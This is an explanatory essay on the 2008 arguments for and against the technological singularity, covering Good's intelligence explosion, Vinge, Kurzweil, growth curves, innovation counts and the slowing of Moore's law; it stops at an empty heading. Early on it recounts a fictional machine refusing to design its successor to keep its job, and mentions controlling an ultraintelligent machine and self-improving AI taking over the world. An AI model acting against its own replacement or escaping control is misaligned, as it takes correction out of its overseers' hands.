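# Objections to the technological singularity and the replies given in 2008

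## What was claimed, and where the 2008 arguments took place

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which minds smarter than any human's cause change so rapid that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. By 2008 the idea had led to best-selling books, an annual conference at Stanford and a lively online following. It had also drawn critics from engineering, neuroscience and philosophy, and that year supporters and critics argued on a mailing list, in a magazine for engineers and on blogs. At least three versions of the claim were in circulation, each with its own premises, so the two sides were sometimes arguing about different claims, and evidence against one may have no bearing on another.

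### Good's argument

The oldest of the three comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows takes up a few lines of the paper. Laid out in steps, with the third made explicit, it goes:

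1. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities of people.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in all such activities, so it can design better machines than people can.
3. Those better machines are also better designers, and the same reasoning applies to them.
4. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. Later writers call this recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly improves its own ability to improve itself.

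Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. In most of his paper, he speculates about how such a machine might work, particularly how a vast artificial neural network could handle memory and meaning. But he gave only one sentence to the step from a machine of ordinary human intelligence to an ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two, which matters because it covers the whole distance from an ordinary person's intelligence to one far beyond the cleverest person's.

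The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument in a way that shows where critics can dispute it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will come soon after AI, and that AI++ will come soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Good's remark about double the cost concerns the step from AI to AI+, while the intelligence explosion itself is the step from AI+ to AI++. A critic who denies that machines can ever match people disputes only the first premise.

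Good's four steps don't assume a trend or a particular speed. A round of redesign could take a week or thirty years. Good predicted that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. The prediction was wrong, but none of the four steps depends on it.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge taught in the mathematics department of San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper he gave at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, he credited Good with "the essence of the runaway" and added two things to it.

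Vinge allowed for a wider choice of routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might reach it, but so might large computer networks together with their users, people linked closely enough to computers, or people whose brains biologists had improved. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades.

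The other claim was that nobody can see past the event. Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us. He said science fiction writers had been the first to feel this, as "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something unknowable. He called the point where the old models fail a "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in conversation, though apparently about ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part.

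Vinge also said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. Few later defenders named such a definite sign that would count against their view.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil argues that technological change speeds up because people use today's tools to make tomorrow's. He also argues that this acceleration follows regular curves. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Anyone who trusts these curves can extend them to predict when machines will reach a given level. Chalmers gives Kurzweil's date for human-level AI as 2030, and traces it to estimates of when engineers will be able to copy the workings of a whole brain. In *The Singularity Is Far*,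 a sceptical response to the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) gives Kurzweil's date for the larger transformation as 2045 "or somewhere around then".

In *Appendix L*, a critical supplement to his own book, Bess repeats Kurzweil's figures for the acceleration of technical progress. By these figures, the technical achievements of the whole twentieth century would fit into twenty years at the pace of 2000. The process then doubles in fourteen years, and again in seven.

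### Three kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per period (dx/dt = kx), so each doubling takes the same time. Those shrinking intervals therefore don't fit the definition, although both sides in 2008 used the word "exponential" freely.

A logistic curve follows the same rule with an added factor that slows growth, dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K). While x is small compared with the ceiling K, this factor is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. As x approaches K, growth slows toward zero, so the whole curve is S-shaped.

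In faster-than-exponential growth, such as dx/dt = kx², the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Chalmers quotes an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996 and later disowned. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole endless series takes four years in total.

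The table compares the three. Each quantity starts at 1 and first doubles after about two years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4 | no finite value |
| 8 | 13.9 | 16 | – |
| 12 | 39.3 | 64 | – |
| 20 | 91.2 | 1,024 | – |

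At year 4 the logistic and exponential columns differ by only about 3%, but by year 20 the exponential value is eleven times the logistic one. The last column follows the formula 4/(4 − t), which has a mathematical singularity at t = 4. Nobody expects a physical machine to reach that point. Chalmers calls this process a speed explosion and says that the laws of physics would stop it early. He distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion because machines could become faster without becoming cleverer, or cleverer without becoming faster.

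### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 Yudkowsky was complaining that people had mashed all these ideas into "Singularity paste". He worked for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which ran workshops on the subject. His *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) separated the ideas and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which people can use to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

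Yudkowsky associates the event horizon view with Vinge. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

Good and Yudkowsky argued for the idea of an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises far above the human level before physical limits stop it.

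Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, is making predictions that are impossible under the event horizon claim. That person is also assuming that chips will keep improving at the old pace after much faster minds take over their design, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim.

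A sound objection to one of these claims may therefore not apply to the others. Proof that Moore's law must end would invalidate a timetable based on it, but Good's argument does not mention transistors. Proof that a designer gains very little from being more intelligent would refute Good's intelligence explosion without changing the record of past trends. The fact that someone can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict a single move counts only against the strong event horizon claim.

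The schools on Yudkowsky's list overlap in practice. Vinge also expected smarter minds to create still smarter ones on ever shorter time scales, which is Good's intelligence explosion, and he based his date on a hardware trend, as in accelerating change. If the trend fails, Vinge loses the date and most of his confidence about timing, but he keeps his argument about how a superhuman mind would affect our ability to predict the future.

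### The texts of 2007 and 2008

Kaj Sotala, a writer sympathetic to the idea, used the division almost at once. His October 2007 article, *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, states each objection in a line or two and usually answers it in a few paragraphs. He classed the first objection, about limits to growth, as mainly a problem for accelerating change. More than half of the list concerns "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a machine that has human welfare among its own goals, and only a few entries deal with whether a singularity would happen. In a notice dated 2022, Sotala calls the article "pretty outdated" and says he keeps it up mostly for its historical value.

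Sotala's answer on extrapolating graphs soon reappeared elsewhere. On 29 January 2008 Thomas McCabe posted a catalogue of objections to SL4, a mailing list for singularity enthusiasts. The subject line, "Singularity Objections: Singularity, exponential growth", suggests that the post was one of a set. *Singularity Objections* (McCabe, 2008) has eight entries, and only the first contains a worked argument. That entry repeats Sotala's answer almost word for word, without credit, and adds a paragraph on how brain research might make the researchers more intelligent and a sentence that breaks off after "there's a very". The second entry is two sentences long and refers back to the first. The other six have only a "rebuttal synopsis" of one to three sentences each. Stray "[edit]" marks suggest that McCabe pasted the text from a wiki, which might also explain the overlap with Sotala if both men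 had worked on the same page. The text is a draft, so where a synopsis looks weak, a better reply may exist in another text of the period.

The best-known critics of that year wrote for *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. The report's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, is openly hostile to Kurzweil and especially to the hope that people now alive will escape death by uploading their minds into computers. Yet it grants that a machine could reproduce all the brain's functions, including consciousness, and calls that "a matter of time". The editors therefore objected mainly to the dates and to immortality, neither of which appears in Good's four steps. Alfred Nordmann, one of the philosophers they invited, criticized the idea of accelerating change. His *Singular Simplicity*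 (2008) describes the singularity as the result of taking exponential growth to its logical conclusion.

Other contributors to the issue included the science writer John Horgan, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, the roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT and the economist Robin Hanson. With a few exceptions, IEEE Spectrum had looked for people who had not publicly argued for or against the singularity. Vinge, whose position was already well known, wrote the closing piece. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he now counted five routes to the singularity, having added a network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects, and thought a single successful experiment might transform the world within hours.

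Also in June 2008, members of SL4 debated whether recursive self-improvement has a limit. That year Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, published the essay "Thinkism", which argued against the belief that thinking alone can produce discoveries. He later wrote on his site The Technium that "Intelligences are only one factor in progress."

The longest exchange of the year was between Yudkowsky and Hanson, who taught economics at George Mason University. It ran through November and December on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a very fast intelligence explosion. Hanson opened on 12 November by asking what would persuade an investor that a small company could improve its own tools until it took over the world, and Yudkowsky replied that brains had once done something similar.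 Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky already knew each other's views well. A selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes a debate about the singularity that both had with Vinge on an email list ten years earlier.

Hardly any of this debate appeared in academic journals. Good had been an eminent academic, but Chalmers found that the discussion after him took place largely in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. Exceptions included a 2007 article in *Minds and Machines* in which J. S. Hall weighed the arguments for and against self-improving AI. Most of the people who answered objections in 2008 were enthusiasts writing in their own names on lists and blogs, and Yudkowsky was paid by an institute that promoted the idea. No referee had asked McCabe or Sotala for sources, and many of their factual claims came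 without them, though that does not make their replies wrong. A fuller academic debate began only after Chalmers's paper, when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* gathered responses to it. *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* includes contributions from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the AI researchers Drew McDermott and Marcus Hutter, and Hanson again.

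## Whether a rising curve can be extended into the future

McCabe's catalogue opens with the objection that extrapolating graphs proves nothing. A graph of past growth shows what happened under certain causes. Extending the line assumes that those causes will continue, and the graph contains no evidence that they will. The objection counts mainly against Kurzweil, who predicted dates by extending curves.

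Nordmann doubted that technical progress was accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% over those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers get better. He attributed the steep rise in productivity charts after 1750 to capitalism, and denied that new markets and a finer division of labour amount to technical progress.

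Even if technology had accelerated, Nordmann thought it "simple-minded" to extend the trend to a singularity. Moore's law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as their plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Its success is therefore a poor reason to expect the same curve in biotechnology or brain science, but enthusiasts expected it in both. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 the connection would be as fast as speech. Nordmann replied that sending each bit takes great concentration, and that nobody could change this without knowing far more about how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

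The arithmetic of that forecast is also shaky, because two measurements fit exponential and linear growth equally well. A rate that grows twentyfold every four years would match ordinary speech (about 150 words a minute) by around 2013 and be more than 200 times faster than speech by 2020, while one that gains the same number of bits every year would reach only 22 letters a minute by 2020.

Readers commenting on the article in 2009 attacked the comparison with the grandmother. One listed dozens of changes since about 1957, from pocket calculators to magnetic resonance imaging. Another pointed out that any such timeline depends on which inventions its author selects. The first reader also made the better point that past acceleration is only supporting evidence. The central question is whether anyone can build a machine that improves itself, and Nordmann hardly discussed it.

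### The logistic argument

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, went further than Nordmann. His main argument, in *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011), is that every exponential that describes a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives the fullest version and applies the logistic rule to rabbits in a fenced field, epidemics, rumours and the sales of a new product. Earlier, in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), he reviewed Kurzweil's book for a forecasting journal and found it lacking in scientific rigour.

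The logistic equation given earlier has the solution

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the moment at which x reaches half of the ceiling K. Long before t₀ the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to the exponential K·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing this exponential by the logistic value gives 1 + e^(k(t − t₀)). If p = x/K is the share of the ceiling reached so far, that ratio equals 1/(1 − p), so the exponential is too high by p/(1 − p).

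| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential too high by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 100% |

While a quantity is below about a tenth of its ceiling, a 10% measurement error is enough to hide the difference between a logistic curve and an exponential. In practice the difference can stay hidden for longer, because the exponential's growth rate is also adjusted to fit the data. Modis found that an exponential described cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve did, even though the total had by then reached some 20% of the ceiling he estimated.

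This means that continued exponential growth can't be inferred from a smooth exponential record. It does not show where the ceiling is, and early data are nearly useless for finding it. For example, Modis's own curve for world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off on a chart whose scale ends at 10 billion people. His curve for the years 0 to 2000 has a ceiling of 1,750 billion, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

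Modis nevertheless claims to know roughly how much growth remains. He argues that a process cannot seriously affect society until it has reached at least 10% of its final size, so a technology that is already changing the world can grow only about tenfold more, or fourteenfold at most. The logistic equation does not imply this rule, and computing is a counterexample. Computers already mattered to banks and armies when Kurzweil was an undergraduate, and he says in his reply, printed with Modis's chapter, that the computing power a dollar buys had since grown several billionfold.

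### New technologies in place of old ones

Kurzweil also complained that Modis had borrowed the S-curves from his book to refute it. He agrees that any particular technology follows an S-curve, but claims that another takes over when the old one levels off, so the broader measure, calculations per second per dollar, keeps growing exponentially. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then turned to transistors and later to integrated circuits. By his count this had happened at least four times. Kurzweil says his law does not cover Modis's examples of car accidents, AIDS cases and national income, because they are not information technologies.

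Modis replied to the argument from successive technologies that small S-curves can join into a large one, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. A larger logistic curve describes each process as a whole. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but he also accepts that there is a final ceiling. Sotala quotes him as saying that "there are limits, but they are not very limiting", and Kurzweil's estimate from physics leaves room for improvement by a further factor of trillions. If the ceiling were a trillion times the present level, computing could double about 36 more times before an exponential forecast was 10% too high.

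The two men disagree about how high the limit on growth is, and the curves don't show this. Physics sets only an upper limit, and growth might stop far below it because the next technology costs too much or because nobody finds one. Kurzweil's reply explains how growth can outlast any single technology, which the logistic argument leaves out. But his evidence that a successor will always turn up is that one has done so four times in one field, so he is again extrapolating, this time from a much shorter series.

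He has also made predictions outside computing. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of him, he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which did not happen. This failure shows how little the trend in computing supports a forecast in medicine, though it doesn't refute the trend itself.

### The chart with the singularity at "now"

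Kurzweil's book includes a chart of great events in evolution and technology that plots the number of years until the next event against the number of years before the present. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kevin Drum of the *Washington Monthly* extended the line to the present day, which implied that the singularity was already happening. Kevin Kelly discussed Drum's result in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800, and that people will still get it in 3006.

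Suppose, for simplicity, that each event falls halfway between the previous one and today. If the first was 1,000 years ago, the next were 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before today. A line on such a chart always runs towards today, because the chart measures every date from today.

Kelly's point about Franklin also assumes that Franklin would choose his own list of events, with more from his own century. Seen from 2000, events in 1000, 1500 and 1750, with the next in 1875, lie on the straight line just described. Seen from 1800, the first three are 800, 300 and 50 years in the past, but the gaps after them are still 500, 250 and 125 years, so the line bends. People probably do favour events from their own century when they choose such lists. Modis, whose list of milestones Kurzweil used for a central graph, had been told that Facebook belonged on the list beside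 the internet. He admits that the apparent acceleration could be a matter of perception, since recent events are easier to remember.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that the chart's only purpose was to show that evolution had sped up in the past. He argued that a straight line may be extended only if it represents exponential growth, with time on a linear scale and the growing quantity on a logarithmic one. Even then, one must first check that the technologies needed to continue the growth are available and "will not saturate".

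This is a better rule than many of his followers used. It also satisfies most of Nordmann's objection, because the check has to come from engineering rather than from the graph. A forecaster who has worked out the engineering for the next twenty years has a reason to extend the curve that far, but no added reason to extend it further.

Modis used his 28 milestones to forecast when the next ones would occur. An exponential fit put them in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022 and an infinite amount of change less than a year later. That forecast failed. His logistic fit, which he preferred, puts the next milestone in 2033. If the language models of the 2020s rank with the internet, this forecast has failed too, but Modis gave no rule for deciding what counts as a milestone. One of his source lists came without dates, and another consisted of his own guesses.

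The choice of curve can determine the forecast by itself. A hyperbola, for example, goes to infinity at a finite date whatever the data are. Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* parodies such extrapolation by fitting hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and taking the date, to the millisecond, from the one that curves upward as a singularity requires.

### Counting inventions per head

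In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, tried to measure innovation directly. He took a published history that lists 8,583 important events in science and technology, kept the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. He reasoned that if technology had no limit, this rate should rise exponentially, because each generation has more to build on. He found that it had peaked in the nineteenth century and fallen through the twentieth.

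Huebner then fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth. The curve peaks in 1873, and the area under it implies that by 2004 technology had reached 85% of its economic limit. He projected 90% for 2018 and 95% for 2038, and expected the rate in 2024 to drop below the highest level of the Dark Ages. Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, compared Huebner to the lookout on the *Titanic*.

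The falling rate comes from the count of innovations, but the 85% comes from the bell curve, which encloses a finite area whatever data it is fitted to. Huebner also divides the count by population. He says that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth and that population grew even faster. People live with all the inventions of their time, so overall change can speed up while the rate per head falls.

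Another weakness is the list itself, which Reason (2005) called subjective. Its units are uneven, with 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. Huebner argued that deleting such minor improvements would make the decline steeper. To avoid the problem, he also counted patents granted to American residents, per head of the American population, and found a peak in 1916. Reason reports that this rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of the peak by 1999. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent law also changed considerably over the period. The same post cites a 2012 comparison by Woodley, in which Huebner's figures correlated at 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. This makes it less likely that the decline is peculiar to Huebner's list, although both histories could share a bias against recent work.

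The results of later counts depend heavily on what is counted. Vice's *Fundamental Innovation Peaked in 1870 and That's a Good Thing* describes a patent study by a group at Santa Fe, who found that wholly new technologies had become rarer since about 1870, while inventors went on combining existing ones in new ways. A chart in *Inventive processes in nature* takes its first seven points from a timeline of inventions and its last two from patent applications, on the assumption that 2% of these are ever put to real use. Doubling that percentage would double those two points.

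Huebner's data cast doubt on the belief that innovation has accelerated by every measure, and they give some statistical support to Nordmann's example of his grandmother. They are much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because Huebner allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in the economics of technology, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate again.

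### What the defenders gave up

Neither Sotala nor McCabe defends the graphs, and both grant that there is no certain evidence of AI in the near future. Sotala answers the objection that nothing can grow forever by saying that an intelligence explosion requires only minds smarter than human ones, not infinite growth. McCabe says that the case for AI does not depend on Kurzweil's graphs, and bases it on computing power, brain research and simulated evolution.

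This is logically sound, since a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it is bad, and Good's four steps don't rely on a curve. But both men also wrote that AI seems likely "in the near future", which is a claim about timing. They supported it by saying that computers as powerful as the brain would be cheap and common within a few decades, which is itself a projection of a hardware trend. Without such projections, they can still argue that machines will surpass people at some point, but not that this will happen by 2045 or within the lifetimes of the catalogue's readers.

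In a comment on Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky conceded that Moore's law doesn't help predict when AI will arrive, because the timing depends on breakthroughs in basic research. He said that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a century before they were achieved and five years before. His argument also counts against Aaronson's guess that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia, because the feeling that a problem is hard doesn't show that its solution is far off.

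### Wars and shortages

The last objection McCabe lists is that a war, resource exhaustion or some other crisis could delay the singularity for a long time. He replies that technology has grown exponentially over the past few centuries, and that even the Second World War "didn't slow the march of technology". The first half of this reply relies on the kind of extrapolation that he had said his case did not need.

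McCabe's claim about the war is at best half right. Huebner found that innovation per head fell during both world wars and was generally lower in wartime. His evidence is weak, because he averaged his points over ten years and used the list already described, but McCabe offered none. In McCabe's favour, one of the 28 milestones Modis compiled groups the war with nuclear energy, the transistor and the discovery of the structure of DNA. The war may have redirected research more than it reduced it.

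Even if McCabe was right about the war, it is a single case, and one in which governments spent heavily on new technology. It doesn't show how research would fare if the materials and energy it needs ran out. It is also a poor guide to a nuclear war, since only two atomic bombs fell in the Second World War, both in its last days. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson saw progress as a few fragile victories and feared that the next collapse would leave no survivors to start again. Michael Vassar replied in the comments that a disaster might throw civilization back to the Middle Ages or even the late Stone Age, but that a slow recovery would only mean more time.

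Vassar's reply holds if the singularity is only delayed. McCabe, too, thought it a worthwhile goal even if it took thousands of years, so a delay would undermine only his date, which had little basis anyway. But a collapse without recovery would prevent the singularity altogether.

Growth can also slow without a disaster. Modis points to nuclear power, which expanded unusually fast in the 1970s until public opposition held it back. He thinks societies restrain runaway trends this way, often without planning to. McCabe's catalogue does not address this possibility, and his example of the war is not relevant to it. Vinge, in his reply printed with Modis's chapter, was more careful than McCabe to allow for disasters. He thought a future without a singularity might be the most bizarre outcome of all, "leaving aside catastrophic failures" such as nuclear war.

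## Whether computer hardware was running out of room

Most predicted dates for the singularity relied on Moore's law, and McCabe's catalogue includes the objection that the law was slowing down. If computers stopped improving, machines with the computing power of a brain would stay expensive and rare, and those dates would lose their basis. The objection had some support in 2008. Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes per second, had hardly risen since 2004, and each new chip factory cost more than the last.

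McCabe replied in one sentence that the original Moore's law, for the number of transistors on a chip, had continued into 2007 and 2008, and that engineers expected it to continue for at least another decade, to 2018 or later. He cited Intel's website for the first claim.

Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom Moore's law is named, said in September 2007 that the law would hold for another ten to fifteen years. One reader in the Slashdot discussion (2007) expected a technology without transistors to take over after that, "so long as there is money to be made from it". Vinge stated a similar condition in IEEE Spectrum's special report. He thought Moore's law could continue for some time if demand for better hardware did, and that demand would last as long as programmers found uses for the hardware.

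People who worked in manufacturing had more doubts. IEEE Spectrum listed the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold among the contributors who found visions of the singularity myopic. *FAB Expectations*, an October 2008 article from SPIE, the international society for optics, describes the engineering problems of the time in lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. In 43 years engineers had reduced the smallest printed features from about 100 microns to 37 nanometres. They could not shrink them by the same factor again, because the pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats about every half a nanometre.

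The article estimates that features will reach atomic scale in the mid-2040s, assuming that they shrink to 0.7 times their width every two years. But at that rate they would shrink from 37 nanometres to one in ten steps, which puts the date at 2028. If the shrinking lasted until 2045, the number of transistors per unit of area would double only every three and a half years, so even the engineers' own timetable allowed for a considerable slowdown.

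Defenders could answer that experts had been wrong about this before. According to SPIE, lithographers joked that the death of their technology was always seven years away. According to an article on Tufts University's website, Erich Bloch, an IBM expert, foresaw the end of Moore's law in 1988. Engineers had also got past barriers that seemed absolute. A lens surrounded by air cannot have a numerical aperture, a measure of the light it gathers, above 1.0. IEEE Spectrum explained in November 2008 that Nikon and ASML had passed this limit in 2005 by putting water between the lens and the silicon. These successes are a reason to distrust any particular date for the end of miniaturization, but the size of atoms still limits how far it can go.

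### One name for several trends

Both sides could claim the evidence because "Moore's law" had several meanings. Moore, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, had already remarked in 1995 that the name covered "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that makes a straight line on semi-log paper, where exponential growth looks straight. At least four quantities matter here:

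- the number of transistors on a chip
- the clock speed
- the amount of computation a dollar buys
- the total computing power that people put to use

For decades, transistor counts and clock speeds rose together. In *Fab Future*, a pessimistic article about lithography, Mack (2008) pointed out that the cost of making a chip had stayed about the same for nearly fifty years while its capabilities grew enormously. Anyone who knew the transistor count could therefore estimate the price of computation. After 2004 the two measures diverged, so a critic could correctly cite clock speeds as evidence of a slowdown while a defender correctly cited the continued growth in transistor counts.

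Confusion about Moore's law continued. In Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip*, Mark Bohr, whose job was to halve the size of Intel's transistors within the decade, explains that Moore's law as commonly understood has been dead for some time.

McCabe chose the measure that suited him best, but it was the wrong one for his argument. His case for AI relied on machines as powerful as a brain becoming cheap, which depends on computation per dollar. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make such machines cheaper if the chip's price also doubles.

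### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor in every dimension and lower its voltage by the same factor. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Shrink everything by a factor of 1.4. The capacitance falls by 1.4 and V² by 2, while the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times faster. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip gets faster and produces no more heat. This is Dennard scaling, and for about thirty years it made higher clock speeds almost free.

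The scheme depends on the voltage, which is squared in the formula. A transistor is a switch that leaks a little current even when it is off. To run it at a lower voltage, engineers must also lower the threshold voltage at which it turns on, and each tenth of a volt they take off the threshold raises the leakage roughly tenfold. By the mid-2000s leakage was wasting a large share of a chip's power, and voltages settled at around one volt. The table shows the effect of one further shrink by a factor of 1.4.

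| Change per generation | Voltage falls as well | Voltage fixed, clock speed rises | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Heat per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With the voltage fixed, raising the clock speed as before doubles the heat per unit area in every generation, and an ordinary fan soon can't remove it. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 1,500 in 2000. In 2004 the company cancelled a Pentium 4 that was to run at 4,000 megahertz, and twenty years later its fastest desktop processors reached about 6,000 for short periods. Instead of raising clock speeds as before, chip designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip.

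Vinge had said that a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s would count against him. Clock speeds did level off at about that time, but because of heat rather than the failure to automate design that he had in mind. The other measures kept rising, so the test only partly supports his critics.

Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, the program can never become more than ten times faster, however many cores it has. The same limit applies to the designers in Yudkowsky's 1996 example of a speed explosion, because they are programs. A chip with twice as many cores can run two such designers at once, but neither gets faster unless its own thinking can run in parallel. Artificial neural networks suit these chips very well, since most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of these multiplications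 can run at once. The end of rising clock speeds therefore held AI back less than a critic in 2008 might reasonably have expected.

### The forecast for 2018

McCabe did not state a doubling time, but two years is the usual one. At that rate, ten years gives five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

| Chips compared | 2008 | 2018 | Growth in transistors | Growth per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
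| Nvidia's largest chips for consumer graphics cards | 1.4 billion (GT200) | 18.6 billion (TU102) | 13 times | 10 times |
| Intel desktop chip and Apple phone chip | 0.73 billion (Core i7) | 6.9 billion (A12) | 9 times | 30 times |

The graphics chips are the fairer comparison because they come from the same company and do the same job. Their transistor count doubled roughly every two and three-quarter years, partly because the chip became 31% larger. The second comparison shows an almost 32-fold increase, but only in transistors per unit of area, and it is between a desktop processor and a phone chip, whose designers pack transistors more tightly. It still shows that in 2018 the best factories could print far smaller circuits than Nvidia was using.

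*Moore's Law's End Reboots Industry* (Merritt 2017) reports a harsher assessment from an expert at a 2017 event. The expert said that transistor density had doubled every eighteen months for 25 years, then every two to three years from about 2000–2005, and more recently about every four years. At a four-year doubling time, density grows by a factor of only 5.7 in a decade. Using eighteen months as the old pace also makes the slowdown look worse, since density would have grown by a factor of about 100 in a decade at that pace.

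McCabe was answering the objection that Moore's law was slowing down. He was right that transistor counts would keep growing until 2018, but the objection was also correct. On the fairer comparison, counts grew by less than half the factor that the usual form of the law implies.

Growth since then has relied increasingly on joining pieces of silicon. Nvidia's largest AI chip had 21 billion transistors in 2017 and 80 billion in 2022, a doubling about every 2.6 years. Its 2024 successor has 208 billion, but it consists of two large pieces connected to act as one. Each piece has only 30% more transistors than the 2022 chip.

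### The price of each doubling

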